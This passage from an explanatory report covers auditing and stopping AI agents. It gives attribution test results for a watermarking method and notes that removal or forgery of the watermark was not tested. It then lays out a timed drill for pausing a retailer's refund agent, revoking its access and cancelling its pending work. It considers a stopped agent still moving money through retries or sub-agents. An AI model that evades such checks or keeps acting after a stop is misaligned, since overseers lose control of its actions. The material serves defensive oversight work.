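| Identify the agent responsible for a failure, with the full transcript | 33–54% | 35–54% without the method |
| The same, after removing agents' names | 21.5–24.5% | 0–4.2% without the method |
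| Identify the step where the failure occurred, after removing agents' names | 4–15% | 3–10% without the method |

The second score is lower (22% against 87%) because finding out whose mistake caused a failure is harder than finding out who wrote a passage. Missing names don't explain the gap, since the auditor in the first test had no names or logs either. Even with a complete transcript, existing techniques identify the responsible agent only about half the time at best. The method clearly helps when names are missing, but it is wrong about three times in four, so its results should be used only as leads for an investigator, never as the basis for blaming a team or a supplier.

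The gain over ordinary watermarking is also modest, between about two and seven percentage points in each setting. The tests used groups of four to six agents. A separate check found no significant loss of accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics, but it used a small model.

The method can't recover tool calls, permissions, approvals or payments, because none of these is in the wording of the final text. It recovers the order in which the agents' passages appear, but not which agents communicated with each other, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge in their work on auditability. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the tests did not cover an attacker who tries to remove or forge it.

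A watermark also has to be built into the software that selects the model's tokens before the text is generated, so a retailer that buys its model as an online service would probably need the vendor to add it. It might identify the agent that wrote the promise in the £300 email, but the instruction "refund £180 on this order" is probably too short to carry a usable pattern. The retailer would do better to spend its money on a second copy of the log.

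### A rehearsal on the refund agent

The retailer can find out most of this before an incident with a drill. Someone outside the platform team picks a past refund, such as the £180 refund that Dana's request led to on 9 November. The investigator gets only the order number and complaint that a customer would supply. She has two hours to answer Goli's five questions, and the team then has 15 minutes to stop a running copy of the agent in a test system. These time limits are suggestions, and Hallam should tighten them as the team improves.

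| Step | Limit | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | 10 minutes | The record leads to the payments sub-agent, the refund agent, Dana and Hallam | The trail ends at a shared login, or someone has to ask Dana |
| Find its permissions | 15 minutes | The investigator finds the permissions in force when the money moved | She can find only today's permissions |
| Explain the decision | 15 minutes | She finds the ALLOW, the rule's version and the facts behind it | She assumes that the rule allowed the refund because the payment went through |
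| Find what it read | 30 minutes | The ticket and order match their fingerprints | She has only their titles, or the text is gone while a dispute is still possible |
| Rebuild the sequence | 50 minutes | Her account agrees with the ledger, and a colleague reaches the same result | She has to match events by time, or relies on the agent's summary |
| Pause the agent | 2 minutes | The enforcement point refuses the next call | The analyst needs permission from someone she can't reach |
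| Revoke its access | 5 minutes | Every old credential fails, including one used directly at the payments service | Any credential works, or nobody has a full list |
| Cancel waiting work | 8 minutes | No retry, sub-agent or late approval moves money | One payment goes through |

Before the stop, the tester should set up a payment retry, a held £450 refund and a running sub-agent. After the stop, a team leader approves the held refund to see whether any test money moves. The tester also needs a token that lasts at least 20 minutes. With the usual one-minute token, a refusal might mean only that the token had expired, so it would not show whether revocation worked.

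Each measurement should run from when the alert fires until someone has confirmed the result, with waiting time recorded separately from working time. If revocation takes five minutes but the analyst spends forty finding the person who can do it, faster software won't help. The retailer should hold at least one rehearsal when Hallam is on leave, so that her deputy, Tom Beck, has to make the decisions. It should also send a test warning to its own public security address and time the reply.

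The first rehearsal should use an ordinary refund. Later rehearsals can use a refund with a retry, a blocked attempt and a human approval, because customers are likely to dispute such cases. Once the test system passes, the team should pause the live agent during a quiet hour, since live systems often have jobs and credentials that nobody copied into the test system.

Every failed step needs an owner, a deadline and a repeat test. If a stopped agent can still move money, the team must fix the fault before the next rehearsal. Hallam should remove the agent's payments tool until the team has shown that the stop works.
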